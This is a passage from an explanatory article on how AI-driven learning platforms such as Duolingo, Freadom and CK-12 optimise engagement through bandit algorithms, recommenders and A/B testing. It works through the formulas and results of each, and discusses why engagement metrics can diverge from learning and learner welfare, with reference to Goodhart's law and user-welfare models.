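# Engagement optimisation in AI-driven learning platforms, and limits on it through user roles, consent and human review

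## Learning platforms, engagement metrics and the people who use them

Engagement optimisation is the use of software to raise a measured response from a product's users, such as the number of days they open it. On a learning platform, the software chooses the next exercise or story, the wording of a hint, and the hour of a reminder. The measured response may rise because people are learning more, but it can also rise when they are not. The dispute over the practice is about how often that happens and who should be able to stop it.

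A fourteen-year-old who has practised Spanish on Duolingo, the language-learning app, every day for four months but not yet today might get a message at ten in the evening warning that their streak is about to end. A streak is a count of consecutive days of practice, and missing a day normally resets it to zero. Jackson Shuttleworth, who leads Duolingo's retention team, recommends a last-chance message of this kind, with 10 pm as the sample hour, in an interview condensed in Podcasts Distilled's *Behind the product*. No parent or teacher has judged that the child needs to practise at that hour. Luis von Ahn, Duolingo's co-founder and chief executive, said in Acquired's *Why Duolingo worked* that an AI system works out when to send notifications and what to put in them, and that its purpose is to get people to come back.

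The child may now do a proper lesson, or may tap through the easiest one to save the number. Either way, Duolingo counts one more active user for that day in its headline statistic. *Duo dedication app serves as a game rather than an education*, an article in the high-school newspaper U-High Midway, describes a student who swipes away one reminder and gets another an hour later. It also reports that students at the school wonder whether the app is helping them learn a language or is just a game.

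### Kinds of platform

Practice apps offer short exercises that people do in their own time. Duolingo is the largest practice app for languages, and its lessons now last about two minutes each, von Ahn said in a Stanford interview published by McDowell (2025). The lessons come with points, levels and leaderboards.

Adaptive tutors put more weight on estimating what the learner already knows. Older mathematics tutors used mastery learning, in which the program sets problems on one concept until the student shows a sufficient grasp of it, then moves on. In the IEEE Spectrum article *How Duolingo’s AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, three Duolingo engineers wrote that this approach is a poor fit for languages because a single sentence can test vocabulary, tense and grammatical gender at once.

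In school systems, a teacher mediates between the learner and the software. Duolingo has a version for schools in which teachers set lessons and track progress, according to ExpressVPN's *What is Duolingo, and how does it work?*.

Chatbot tutors use a language model to hold a conversation with the learner. In Duolingo's version, Video Call, the learner talks to an animated character. Sanders (2026), in *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, reported that a call once cost the company about 30 cents and now costs well under one cent, which let Duolingo move the feature to a cheaper subscription with about ten times as many users. The lower cost also matters for engagement, because it removes most of Duolingo's financial reason to limit heavy use.

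### Metrics, proxies and tests

An engagement metric is a logged measure of use, such as lessons completed, time spent or days active. Duolingo's main one is daily active users, which the shareholder letter in Duolingo's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) defines as the unique users who engage with the app, or with the learning section of the website, on a calendar day. Someone who practises for two minutes therefore counts the same as someone who practises for two hours. Duolingo had 64.9 million daily active users in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). Duolingo also tracks the share of current daily users who return the next day, and Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo daily active users reach 58.7 million as retention hits record 84%* (2026) puts the latest value at 84%.

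Such numbers are proxies, quantities that people measure and optimise in place of the one that matters. Here they stand in for learning gain, the change in what a learner can do unaided, which takes a test before and a test after to establish. More broadly, they stand in for learner welfare, which is what is good for the learner overall, including wellbeing and time left for other things. Even a measure with "learning" in its name may be a proxy. The Duolingo engineers judged learning by how quickly people advanced to harder material in the app, which is closer to learning gain than minutes of use but still doesn't test what anyone can say in Spanish without the app.

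A recommender system is software that ranks or selects items for a user by predicting how the user will respond. Its reward function, the formula that scores each outcome, determines what it optimises for. The formula for a reminder system might give a score of 1 if the learner finishes a lesson that evening and 0 otherwise. A message that appeals to guilt and one that appeals to curiosity would then score the same if they led equal numbers of learners to finish a lesson. An A/B test gives random groups of users different versions of something and compares their behaviour.

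### The optimisation loop

The optimisation runs as a loop, and Duolingo's system for choosing exercises is a clear instance of it.

1. Log behaviour. The platform records right answers, wrong answers and, in newer versions, the point at which someone gives up. Duolingo's users solve something like 1.3 billion exercises a day.
2. Predict the response. A model named Birdbrain estimates how likely this learner is to get this exercise right.
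3. Choose an action. A second program, the Session Generator, uses the predictions to assemble the next lesson, hard enough to teach something and easy enough that the learner stays.
4. Observe what the learner does.
5. Update the estimates, and start again.

The first version of Birdbrain was simple enough to write down, at least in outline. Give the learner an ability *a* and the exercise a difficulty *d*. A standard model of this type puts the probability of a correct answer at

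p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)),

which is one half when ability equals difficulty and climbs towards 1 as ability pulls ahead. After the answer, write y = 1 for right and y = 0 for wrong, and add k(y − p) to *a* while subtracting it from *d*, where *k* is a small step size. If the model expected success with p = 0.9, a right answer raises the ability estimate by only 0.1k, but a wrong one lowers it by 0.9k. Chess ratings work in the same way: surprises move the numbers and expected results barely do. The second version replaced the single ability score with 40 numbers, which a neural network computes from the learner's history, and it updates them within minutes instead of overnight.

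The five steps can be used for purposes other than teaching. In a tutor, the model predicts whether a learner will answer correctly, and the system aims for a suitable level of difficulty. Much the same parts can make a system for reminding people to use the app, if the model instead predicts whether they will return and the system maximises those returns.

In a slower, outer loop, employees propose a change to the product, test it on a random group, read the metrics and keep what worked. On the August earnings call, von Ahn credited this process, which Duolingo calls the Green Machine, with the vast majority of the company's user growth (AllMind, *Q2 2026 Duolingo Inc Earnings Call*, 2026). Sanders reported that Duolingo now runs hundreds of A/B tests a week, and that it ran about 90% more in the latest month than a year earlier. Shuttleworth's team has run more than 600 on the streak alone.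 One changed a button's label from "continue" to "commit to my goal", and retention rose significantly, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *Behind the product*.

### Where a limit can act

A limit can apply at four points in the loop: the objective, the allowed actions, the data, and the release of a change.

Changing the reward function is the most direct way to change what the system optimises for, but the reward function is only part of a company's objective. Lenny's Newsletter lists building teams around metrics such as daily active users and retention among the lessons of the Shuttleworth interview. 24/7 Wall St. reported that Duolingo has set aside $11.4 million for a company-wide staff bonus that depends on growth in daily active users. If Duolingo rewrote the reminder system's reward function but kept the bonus, it would change the fast feedback loop in the software, while the slower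 one, through staff incentives, would still favour growth in daily active users.

A limit on allowed actions rules out some options however well they score. Duolingo, for example, stops sending reminders after five days without a response. It also gives child accounts no leaderboards and no way to add friends, according to Internet Matters, a guide for parents. The child-account restriction is a role-conditioned rule, which permits or forbids an action according to who the user is. Von Ahn told his Stanford audience that he thought the company should let people know when it was stopping the reminders, so the last message was changed to read roughly that they did not seem to be working and would stop for now. The message brought back a lot of people, who felt that the app was giving up on them. He called the result "extremely passive-aggressive" and said nobody had intended that. Because the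 courtesy also worked as a notification, the metric gave no reason to remove it.

Limits on data work differently, because a system cannot respond to what it never records. The first version of Birdbrain received no data from the roughly 20% of lessons that people started but did not finish. The engineers suspected that many of these learners had quit when they reached something daunting, so the second version collects data during the lesson. This data helps a tutor find what is too hard, and it would be just as useful for finding what makes people leave, for whatever purpose. Duolingo's rules for children under 13 mainly restrict identifying data. The policy text in ConductAtlas' *Child User Data Collection and COPPA Compliance* rules out names and email addresses but allows collection for the service's internal operations, a phrase that seems broad enough to cover the practice log the loop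 runs on.

The last point is release. Duolingo first ran Birdbrain in "shadow mode", logging its predictions without acting on them, and then switched it on for a fraction of learners in a controlled test. Those learners spent more time on task and progressed faster. The engineers were relieved, because earlier improvements had often forced a trade-off between learning and engagement. A guardrail metric is a measure that must not worsen. A company uses learning as a guardrail metric if it refuses to release any change that lowers the learning measure, whatever happens to engagement.

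### Roles and interests

The word "user" covers people in very different positions. A rough map looks like this.

| Role | Main interest | Who pays | Freedom to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child learner | Learning, play, keeping up with friends | A parent, a school or advertisers | At home, yes; from a product the school assigns, no |
| Adult learner | A skill for work, study or pleasure | The learner, or advertisers | Yes, at any moment |
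| Parent | The child's progress, safety and time | Often the parent | Can delete an app at home, not a school assignment |
| Teacher | Progress across a class, and knowing who is stuck | Usually the school | Limited once the school has chosen |
| School administrator | Results, price, compliance with the law | The school's budget | Yes, though often only when a contract ends |
| Vendor | Growth, revenue and its educational mission | Receives the money | Can withdraw the product |

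A learning platform's vendor faces conflicting demands from users, investors and employees. In Masters of Scale's *Duolingo’s battle for learning in an AI world* (2026), Duolingo co-founder Luis von Ahn described them in what he admitted was a caricature: users want the best possible learning for free, investors want the company to charge every user as much as it can, and employees want the product to be free and to make a lot of money. About 10% of Duolingo's monthly users pay, and they bring in about 90% of its revenue. Von Ahn believes that putting education first will also make the most money in the long run, but he conceded that he could not prove it.

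When users can leave a platform, the risk of losing them puts some limit on how it treats them. Duolingo explains in its shareholder letter that it used to raise income per user mainly by adding small amounts of friction, such as more advertisements and more prompts to subscribe. It came to believe that this was slowing user growth and decided to ease off, without being asked to by a regulator. It estimates that this will cost more than $50 million in forgone bookings in 2026. But the risk of losing users doesn't discourage designs that annoy people a little without driving them away.

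A pupil whose school has assigned a product lacks the leverage that comes from being able to quit. Von Ahn says a classroom can frustrate learners more than Duolingo can because they have to be there, while a Duolingo user can switch to Instagram or TikTok with one click. When a product is assigned, a high completion rate may show only that the teacher set the work. The people who could cancel the product work in an office and see a dashboard, which may well consist of engagement metrics.

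Roles are also hard to establish. According to *Duolingo*, an EU guide from Better Internet for Kids, a child who registers as under 13 gives a parent's email address and gets a private profile without advertisements, though ConductAtlas reads the 2026 policy as allowing non-personalised advertisements. But Duolingo does not verify age, so a ten-year-old who types the wrong birth year can end up with a standard account and all its social features.

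### The case for engagement

Luis von Ahn has argued many times for optimising engagement. In *How to make learning as addictive as social media* (2023), he openly describes borrowing psychological techniques from social media and mobile games, because he thinks learners lack motivation rather than explanations. The host of the podcast Decoder, in a transcript on Metacast, summarised this as "you can't teach someone who isn't there". Von Ahn points out that books have taught every subject well for centuries, and that anyone could learn quantum physics from one but hardly anyone does. The first courses he built with his co-founder, Severin Hacker, had 30-minute lessons with no game elements, and the two could not get themselves to do the lessons.

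The second part of the argument is about time. Von Ahn estimates that an English speaker needs about 500 hours to learn Spanish, and he thinks the choice of method matters less than turning up, as with exercise machines. He grants that Duolingo probably teaches "a little less" than a classroom in the same time, because it has to frustrate people less, but thinks the extra time learners spend more than makes up for it. If a learner gains *r* per hour and stays for *t* hours, the total gain is r × t, so a design that cuts *r* by a fifth while doubling *t* leaves the learner with 1.6 times as much.

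Von Ahn says that 80% of Duolingo's American users were not learning a language before they used the app. Without its playful lessons, they would probably have no lessons at all, so a good evening class is the wrong comparison.

This is a strong argument, because nobody learns from an app they have stopped opening. But it is an argument for more hours of learning, while the company's main metric counts days of use. At the Stanford event, a student with a streak of 2,602 days said she did one lesson a day and had no reason to do more. If each lesson took two minutes, she studied for about 87 hours over those seven years. Someone who studies for two minutes a day and someone who studies for half an hour each add one to the count of daily active users, but the first would need 41 years to reach 500 hours and the second less than three.

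The argument also depends on the learner being free to leave. Von Ahn said it "doesn't matter" whether Duolingo turns its English Test into a game, because people who need the test to get into a university have to take it anyway. Pupils also have to do much of the work that schools assign. The timetable already requires them to be there, so a streak or a late reminder has to be justified by what it adds to learning in that time, or by a reason for pupils to spend more of the evening on the work.

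## How a learning platform optimises for engagement

Duolingo, the Indian reading app Freadom and the American non-profit CK-12 have each published a description of a working optimiser that is detailed enough to follow from input to result. Duolingo's optimiser chooses reminders, Freadom's chooses stories and CK-12's chooses hints. Their methods are related and differ mainly in their measure of success.

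### Duolingo's reminder bandit

Duolingo keeps a pool of pre-written reminders, such as "Time for [language]", and used to pick among them at random. In their 2020 paper *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, Duolingo staff Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles described the algorithm that replaced random selection. Duolingo may well use a different one now.

A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and comes to pick the best-scoring ones more often. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler tries many of them, tracks what each pays, and plays the better ones more. In a blog post about the system, Duolingo explained that the "payout" was a learner completing a lesson. The data Duolingo released with the paper record whether the learner did so within two hours of the reminder.

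The engineers started from the results of about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. An ordinary bandit algorithm would have handled this data badly for two reasons.

One is that many reminders suit only some people. A message about a streak wager makes sense only if the learner has made one, and some messages can go out only on Mondays. The eligibility conditions were there to keep the messages sensible, though the same mechanism could keep a type of message away from children. They make raw success rates misleading. Learners on long streaks usually practise whatever message they get, so a message written for them looks better than it is. Yancey and Settles therefore scored each message *a* by a relative difference,

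s(a) = (m⁺ − m⁻) / m⁻,

where m⁺ is the share of learners who did a lesson after receiving the message, and m⁻ is the share among learners who could have received it but got a different one. If 60% of long-streak learners practise after the streak message and 60% practise after any other, the streak message scores zero.

The other reason is novelty. A reminder works better on someone who has not seen it lately, but a standard bandit finds the best option and keeps using it. The Duolingo system subtracts a penalty that fades with time:

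s*(a) = s(a) − γ × 0.5^(d/h).

Here *d* is the number of days since this learner last got the message, γ is the penalty for a message the learner has just seen, and *h* is the half-life, the time the penalty takes to halve. Duolingo took the shape of this curve from its model of how people forget vocabulary.

The last step turns scores into a choice. The system picks message *a* with probability

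P(a) = e^(s*(a)/τ) / Σ e^(s*(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the messages *b* for which the learner is eligible. This rule is called a softmax. A small τ makes the top message a near certainty, and a large one makes the choice almost random. Some randomness is useful, because without it the system would collect no new data on the other messages.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner is eligible for two messages. Message A brings back 11% of those who get it, compared with 10% for the alternatives, so s(A) = 0.10. Message B brings back 10.6%, compared with 10%, so s(B) = 0.06. The learner saw A five days ago and has never seen B. If γ = 0.12 and h = 5, A's score falls by 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 to 0.04, while B's stays at 0.06. With τ = 0.02, the exponentials are e² ≈ 7.4 for A and e³ ≈ 20.1 for B, so the system sends B with probability 0.73. If the learner had never seen A either,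 the system would have sent A with probability 0.88.

In Duolingo's live test, the bandit raised daily active users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%. Half a percent of Duolingo's present daily users is about 325,000 people, which is a lot for a change in the sentence sent to them. The best sentence depended on the course. "Time for [language]" worked very well for people learning Chinese but usually less well than other sentences for people learning English.

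Under the two-hour reward, a message counts as a success if it moves a lesson from nine in the evening to seven, even though the learner studies no more than before. A message also counts as a success if it gets someone to do one lesson and then turn off reminders for good. The live test corrects for the first problem, because an earlier lesson doesn't increase the day's number of active users. It would detect the second only if it ran long enough for the drop in active users to show.

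Duolingo has since said more about when it sends notifications than about how it words them. In the interview that Lenny Distilled condensed, Shuttleworth said the company sends two streak notifications a day, the first at a fixed interval of 23 and a half hours after the previous day's practice. He thinks people mostly welcome the message because they care about their streak.

### Freadom's story recommendations

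Children aged 3 to 12 use the Freadom app to learn to read English from short illustrated stories. Human editors used to choose the stories for each school grade. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in which a ranking for each child replaced the editors' choices in one section of the app.

The system first needed a numerical measure of engagement. A story scored 1 if the child finished it, 0.5 if the child started but abandoned it, 0.3 if the child opened its description without starting it, and 0 if the child saw it and skipped it. A story the child never had a chance to see got no score, so that lack of opportunity did not count as dislike.

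The scores form a table with a row for each child, a column for each story and mostly empty cells. Matrix factorisation fills in the gaps. It assigns every child a short list of numbers *u* and every story a list *v* of the same length, and predicts

score = σ(u · v + b₀ + b_child + b_story), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The *b* terms capture how much this child reads in general and how popular the story is. The product u · v measures how well the story matches the child's taste. Suppose the first number in each list relates to animals and the second to humour, though nobody labels them in advance. For a child with u = (1.2, −0.5) and a story with v = (1.0, 0.4), u · v = 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. If the *b* terms add up to −0.5, the predicted score is σ(0.5), or about 0.62.

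Once a week the system ranked the stories by predicted score and showed the child the top 15. It removed each story once the child started it. If the child was active in the section for two days without finishing any of the top three, the system removed those three as well.

The trial ran from 22 July to 4 August 2021. It included only children with at least 60 earlier story interactions, about 15% of users, because the method needs a history. Of the 7,750 users in the experiment, 3,023 opened the app during the two weeks and 525 viewed a story in the section that had changed. Engagement in that section rose by 60%, with a standard error of 17 percentage points. Across the whole app it rose by 14%, with a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be from about zero to 28%.

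The absolute gains were small. Estimated reading time per child rose from 12.7 to 15.2 minutes over the two weeks, and the number of finished stories rose from 1.9 to about 2.3. The average score per story hardly changed, which suggests that the children opened more stories but did not get further into each one. The gain came mostly from children who liked less popular stories, for whom the effect in the section was 0.33 points, compared with 0.04 for the others. This seems to help children with unusual tastes, who no longer have to search for something to read.

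A weakness of the scoring is that a child who opens four descriptions and reads nothing adds 1.2 points to the total, more than a child who finishes one story. This can't fully account for the result, because the number of finished stories also rose. But that number is still a measure of use, and the score excludes answers to the quizzes that generally come with Freadom stories.

Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure learning. They chose engagement because learning is hard to measure accurately and the results take longer. They also could not tell what the extra minutes replaced, which matters if some children would otherwise have been reading a book. Freadom's maker assumes that more reading in the app helps children learn. It switched the system on for all eligible users when the trial ended.

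### CK-12's choice of hints

CK-12 offers free online science courses to middle and high school students. When a student gets a practice question wrong, the program shows one piece of help and asks for a second attempt. Subject experts wrote several pieces of help for most questions, including short hints, a paragraph from the lesson and definitions of key words. The program can also reveal the first letter of the answer or remove a wrong option. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) used a separate bandit algorithm for each question to find out which piece of help worked best.

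Between August 2022 and May 2023, CK-12's program chose at random which help to give, about 23.8 million times for about a million students. The team then used these records to work out the best option for each question and began using those options. CK-12 tested the options first and used the best ones afterwards, whereas Duolingo's softmax does both at the same time.

The designers of the practice system wanted to promote knowledge and engagement, and could observe neither. After comparing several stand-ins they settled on

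R = 0.4 × reattempt + 0.6 × ability.

The first term is 1 if the second attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is a statistical estimate of the student's ability, based on their first answers to all the questions in the session and adjusted for the difficulty of those questions. The first term is included partly to increase engagement, since a student who gets past the current question is more likely to keep going.

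One biology question about membrane proteins shows what the weights do.

| Help shown | Right on second attempt | Ability estimate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | −0.167 | 0.025 |
| Hint: "mono-" means single | 69.3% | 0.195 | 0.394 |
| Hint: the meaning of "integral" | 25.5% | −0.219 | −0.029 |
| Paragraph from the lesson | 77.4% | 0.088 | 0.363 |
| Definitions of key words | 25.9% | −0.228 | −0.033 |

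The paragraph gives detailed information and produces the most correct second attempts. The hint about "mono-" leaves more for the student to work out, and students who saw it did better over the whole session. The hint's reward is 0.4 × 0.693 + 0.6 × 0.195 = 0.394, so it ranks first under the combined formula, but the paragraph would rank first if only the second attempt counted. Two of the experts' four aids did no better than giving no aid, which is a good reason to test them.

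However, the hint's lead of 0.031 could be due to chance. The margin of error on each reward is nearly 0.08, even though the hint and the paragraph were each seen by more than 900 students. Ability estimates vary widely between sessions for reasons unrelated to the hint.

This noise pushes designers towards short-term measures. The number of students needed to tell two options apart grows roughly with σ²/δ², where σ² is the variance of the measure and δ is the gap between the options. For second attempts in the biology course, the average variance was 0.221 and the average gap between the best and worst option was 0.230, so σ²/δ² is about 4. For ability, the figures were 3.621 and 0.302, so it is about 40. By this rough calculation, optimising ability takes nine or ten times as many students as optimising second attempts. Schmucker and colleagues found statistically significant differences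 between the options on 70.5% of questions for second attempts, but on only 11% for ability.

For each question, the algorithm finds the option with the most correct second attempts, a short-term measure, and the option with the best combined reward, a longer-term one. It chooses the first option unless a statistical test shows that the second has a significantly better combined reward.

Across 1,336 biology questions, training on second attempts alone gave an average ability score of 0.101, close to the 0.105 from training on ability and well above the 0.058 from random help. The gap between the two training methods was wider on the 178 questions where the choice of help made a detectable difference to ability. On those, training on second attempts gave 0.250, training on ability gave 0.332, and random help gave 0.146. Training on the short-term measure therefore achieved a little over half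 of the gain over random help that training on ability did. The data for the other questions are too noisy to show whether there was a similar loss.

Another drawback of using second attempts as a measure is that help can improve the results by giving away part of the answer. The trained system chose to reveal the first letter on about 32% of fill-in-the-blank questions and to remove a wrong option on 27% of multiple-choice ones. After one wrong guess on a four-option question, removing another wrong option raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in three to one in two. This probably explains some of the improvement in second attempts.

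The live test, in the spring and early summer of 2023, compared the trained system with help chosen at random across more than 166,000 practice sessions. The rate of correct second attempts rose by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the course. In biology it rose from 58.5% to 68.3%, the share of sessions in which the student reached the target of ten correct answers rose from 67.6% to 71.2%, and the ability score rose from 0.866 to 1.013. Judging by the published margins of error, individual ability scores have a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the gain in that score is small, at roughly 0.06 standard deviations, but it costs nothing to deliver and thousands of students get it every day. In physics the gain in completed sessions was within the margin of error.

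Personalising the help added almost nothing. The team checked about 7,500 pieces of help to see whether choosing by the student's ability, speed or history would beat giving everyone the option that was best on average. The improvement was significant for only three pieces on second attempts and one on ability. Children's tastes in stories seem to differ more than the help they need with a question, at least when most questions test recall, as they did here.

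### What the rewards leave out

All three formulas can give the maximum reward for a learner who forgets everything within a week. Duolingo's reward is determined two hours after the reminder, Freadom's when the child finishes or abandons a story, and CK-12's by the end of the practice session. CK-12's comes closest to measuring learning gain because it includes first answers to later questions, but those answers come only a few minutes later, on a related topic, and are a weaker measure than tests before and after.

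The formulas also subtract nothing for the time a learner spends, so a hint that takes five minutes to understand scores the same as one that takes ten seconds if the learner's answers are the same. On Freadom, more time in the app was one of the results the researchers hoped for.

It is reasonable to judge Duolingo's reminders by whether people come back, since a reminder can't teach anyone Spanish, and to leave the teaching to Birdbrain, the model that helps choose exercises. This works as long as the lessons people come back for are worth doing. But the reminder's reward is the same for a difficult new lesson and the easiest old one, so it would not change if people started coming back for lessons that weren't worth doing.

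Engagement can enter a reward in another way. Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, designed a tutor that chooses the next item to study by

value = learning gain now + p × expected value of what follows,

where *p* is the probability that the learner carries on. The learning gain has two parts. One is 1 minus the probability that the learner could already recall the item, and the other is a weighted measure of how much the review lengthens the memory's half-life. The recall probability is 2^(−t/h), the same halving curve that Duolingo used to let old reminders recover.

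In this formula, keeping a learner counts only for what the learner will go on to learn. If the later lessons teach nothing, the second term is *p* times zero, however likely the learner is to stay. In the reminder bandit, a lesson that teaches nothing still gives a reward of 1. In an evaluation on 23 million learning records from 33,700 language learners, the tutor beat rival methods on course completion and final test scores. That is encouraging, but logged records are weaker evidence than a trial with live learners, and the learning gains in the formula are predictions from a model that assumes perfect recall straight after study.

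### A/B tests as an optimiser

A company that runs enough A/B tests optimises its product even if the product contains no learning algorithm. If *M* is the metric and *x* the current version of the app, a variant *x′* replaces *x* whenever *M(x′)* exceeds *M(x)* by more than chance would explain, and the next test starts from the winner. Computer scientists call this hill climbing. The staff supply the options, the metric serves as the reward, and the release rule chooses between the options, as a softmax can in a learning algorithm.

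Duolingo tests every change on half its users first, according to *Lessons From The Green Owl*, an account of four years at the company. The account also mentions an experiment that lowered one character's voice by 5%. Duolingo gave two typical results in an undated post about streaks. A new animation for extending a streak made new learners 1.7% more likely to be using the app seven days later. Letting people hold two "streak freezes", each of which protects a streak through a missed day, raised the number of daily active learners by 0.38%.

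Such gains compound. If one in ten of the 600 streak experiments had raised daily users by 0.38%, the 60 together would have raised them by about 26% (1.0038^60 ≈ 1.26). But some apparent improvements will be flukes. If none of the 600 changes had any effect, a team using the usual 5% threshold would still expect about 15 to look like improvements. Duolingo's huge samples make small effects easier to detect, but they don't lower that error rate.

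The same post reports that learners who reach a seven-day streak are 3.6 times more likely to finish their course. This is much weaker evidence than the two experiments, because people keen enough to finish a course are also more likely to practise seven days running.

Hill climbing can produce designs that nobody planned. According to Lenny's Newsletter, Duolingo originally tied the streak to points, which confused people, and the streak did better after the company cut the requirement to one lesson a day. The change made the streak easier to understand, and it also set a low bar for a day's study. In another test, Duolingo added a button that let learners decline a streak goal, and engagement went up. Shuttleworth's explanation was that people felt more committed to a goal when they had been free to decline it. To keep people coming back, he also advises giving them more flexibility at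 the start of a streak and less once it is long, because by then they don't want to lose it.

Whether this process increases use at the expense of learning depends mostly on what else the company measures and who makes the final decisions. According to the same former insider, Duolingo also measures how fast users progress through a course, how long they spend on exercises and how often they answer correctly, and it "almost never" releases a change that raises engagement but hurts learning. If that is accurate, Duolingo treats learning as a guardrail metric, though an informal one.

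How well optimisation works depends on the measures a platform uses. Duolingo researchers Portnoff, Gustafson and colleagues (2021) explained in *Methods for Language Learning Assessment at Scale* that answers to ordinary exercises cannot adequately assess learners, because learners choose what order to study in and how much old material to repeat. A design that nudged people towards old lessons would raise the share of right answers without anyone having learned more. Duolingo therefore developed two ways of adding separate test items to the app.

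Executives also choose which metric comes first. In August 2026, Duolingo forecast lower revenue than Wall Street expected as it put engagement ahead of near-term income, Sriram (2026) reported in *Duolingo’s soft quarterly revenue outlook overshadows stronger user growth forecast*. Such a priority can change which variants pass in many tests at once. For example, a variant with fewer advertisements might have failed under the old priority but could now pass.

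## Why engagement and learner welfare can diverge

People who use a learning platform more tend to learn more. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) explains that engagement is central to research on large-scale learning because it is easy to observe and predicts short-term results. It also says that people learn more from answering questions than from watching videos. Problems start when designers use software to raise engagement, expecting learning to follow.

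### Goodhart's law

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and all four can occur on a learning platform.

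In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, picking whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. A reminder that ranks first in a test usually does so through some mixture of getting people to study, making them feel guilty, and chance.

The extremal variant concerns relationships that hold over an ordinary range and fail outside it. Among people who practise one to five days a week, those who practise on more days may well learn more. That pattern is a poor guide to how much the student with the 2,602-day streak learns from one lesson a day.

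In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, raising the measure does not bring the goal any closer. A design that coaxes more Duolingo learners to a seven-day streak doesn't make them as keen as learners who reached it unprompted. A streak freeze lengthens a streak without adding any practice on the day it covers.

The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires a second party with its own aims, which need not be hostile. Examples include a learner who taps through the easiest lesson to save a streak and a team whose bonus depends on daily active users. Manheim and Garrabrant link this variant to Campbell's law, the principle that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

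### What selection picks out

A little algebra shows how much of this to expect. Suppose a company tests many versions of a lesson, and each version changes engagement by E = L + X, compared with the average version. *L* is engagement that comes from learning, because people return when they feel they are getting somewhere useful and are right about it. *X* is engagement from everything else, such as guilt, novelty, prizes and ease. If *L* and *X* are independent and follow bell curves, a version with total effect *e* has

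expected L = e × σ_L² / (σ_L² + σ_X²),

where σ_L and σ_X are the standard deviations. If *X* varies twice as much as *L*, learning accounts for a fifth of the winner's lead. Running more tests produces winners with bigger leads, but the share stays at a fifth.

Even so, learning improves a little with each winner, unless the versions that teach more are also less fun. With the same spreads and a correlation of −0.6 between *L* and *X*, the numerator becomes 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the version with the highest engagement will, on average, teach slightly less than a typical version, and more testing will reduce learning further.

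*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which optimising a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. It proves that which law applies depends on how often the gap between goal and measure is very large. If a few designs bring people back in huge numbers for reasons unrelated to learning, a company that runs hundreds of tests a week is likely to find them.

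### One user, two selves

Engagement can also mislead a company whose only aim is to make its users happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) start from this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They model each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, and count only the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. They had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but an app that serves one short exercise after another has the same form.

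The model makes these assumptions:

- While the reflective self is still interested, each item is worth *v* to it on average. After each item there is a probability *q* that the interest continues. Once the interest ends, further items are worth nothing.
- Every item costs *W*, the value of whatever the user could be doing instead.
- After each item there is a probability *p* that the impulsive self wants another one, and then the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.
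- The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it knows how sessions turn out on average.

The expected number of items in a session is then

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected welfare from it is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted. The second covers the items the user consumes after the reflective self wants to stop, at a loss of *W* per item. If *S* would be negative, the user stays away and *T* is zero.

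With v = 3 and W = 1, and invented values for *p* and *q*, four designs compare as follows.

| Design | p | q | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds interest longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |

The second and third designs produce sessions of the same length, so an A/B test that measures only session length would score them equally, although one gives users ten times the welfare of the other. Engagement climbs steadily as the company raises *p* to 0.8, but beyond that users leave altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only *p* changes, the value that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero welfare.

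Some pull can still benefit users. A points system might make practice both more enjoyable and harder to stop. If *v* rises with *p* as v = 3 + 2p, and *q* stays at 0.5, welfare peaks at 5 when *p* is 0.5, compared with 4 when there is no pull. But session length keeps growing until *p* reaches about 0.88, where welfare has fallen to zero.

Another cause of divergence, besides the impulsive self, is that engagement goes up when content takes longer to give people what they came for and is worth less per item. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. They also show that engagement is a good guide to welfare when no item is very hard to put down and all items have roughly equal value. The second condition looks unlikely to hold in a language course, where one exercise introduces a new tense and the next repeats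 a word the learner has known for months.

The model partly supports Duolingo's choice to count daily users instead of minutes. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so daily user counts contain information about welfare that session length lacks. But a visit shows only that the learner expects a net benefit, which may be very small. A late-evening reminder may also get a response from the impulsive self before the reflective self has made a decision, much as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a video embedded in another site can.

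The model is not based on data, so it explains how more use can accompany lower welfare but not how often this happens. It also leaves out habits and treats every item as an independent draw from the same pool. This means nothing a user does today can make tomorrow's item more valuable, which is a large omission when the model is applied to education.

### Difficulty, fluency and knowing when to stop

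People are much worse at telling whether a lesson taught them anything than whether a video amused them. An app logs how quickly and accurately someone answers during practice. Bjork (1999) calls this performance and distinguishes it from learning, a lasting change that an observer can only infer.

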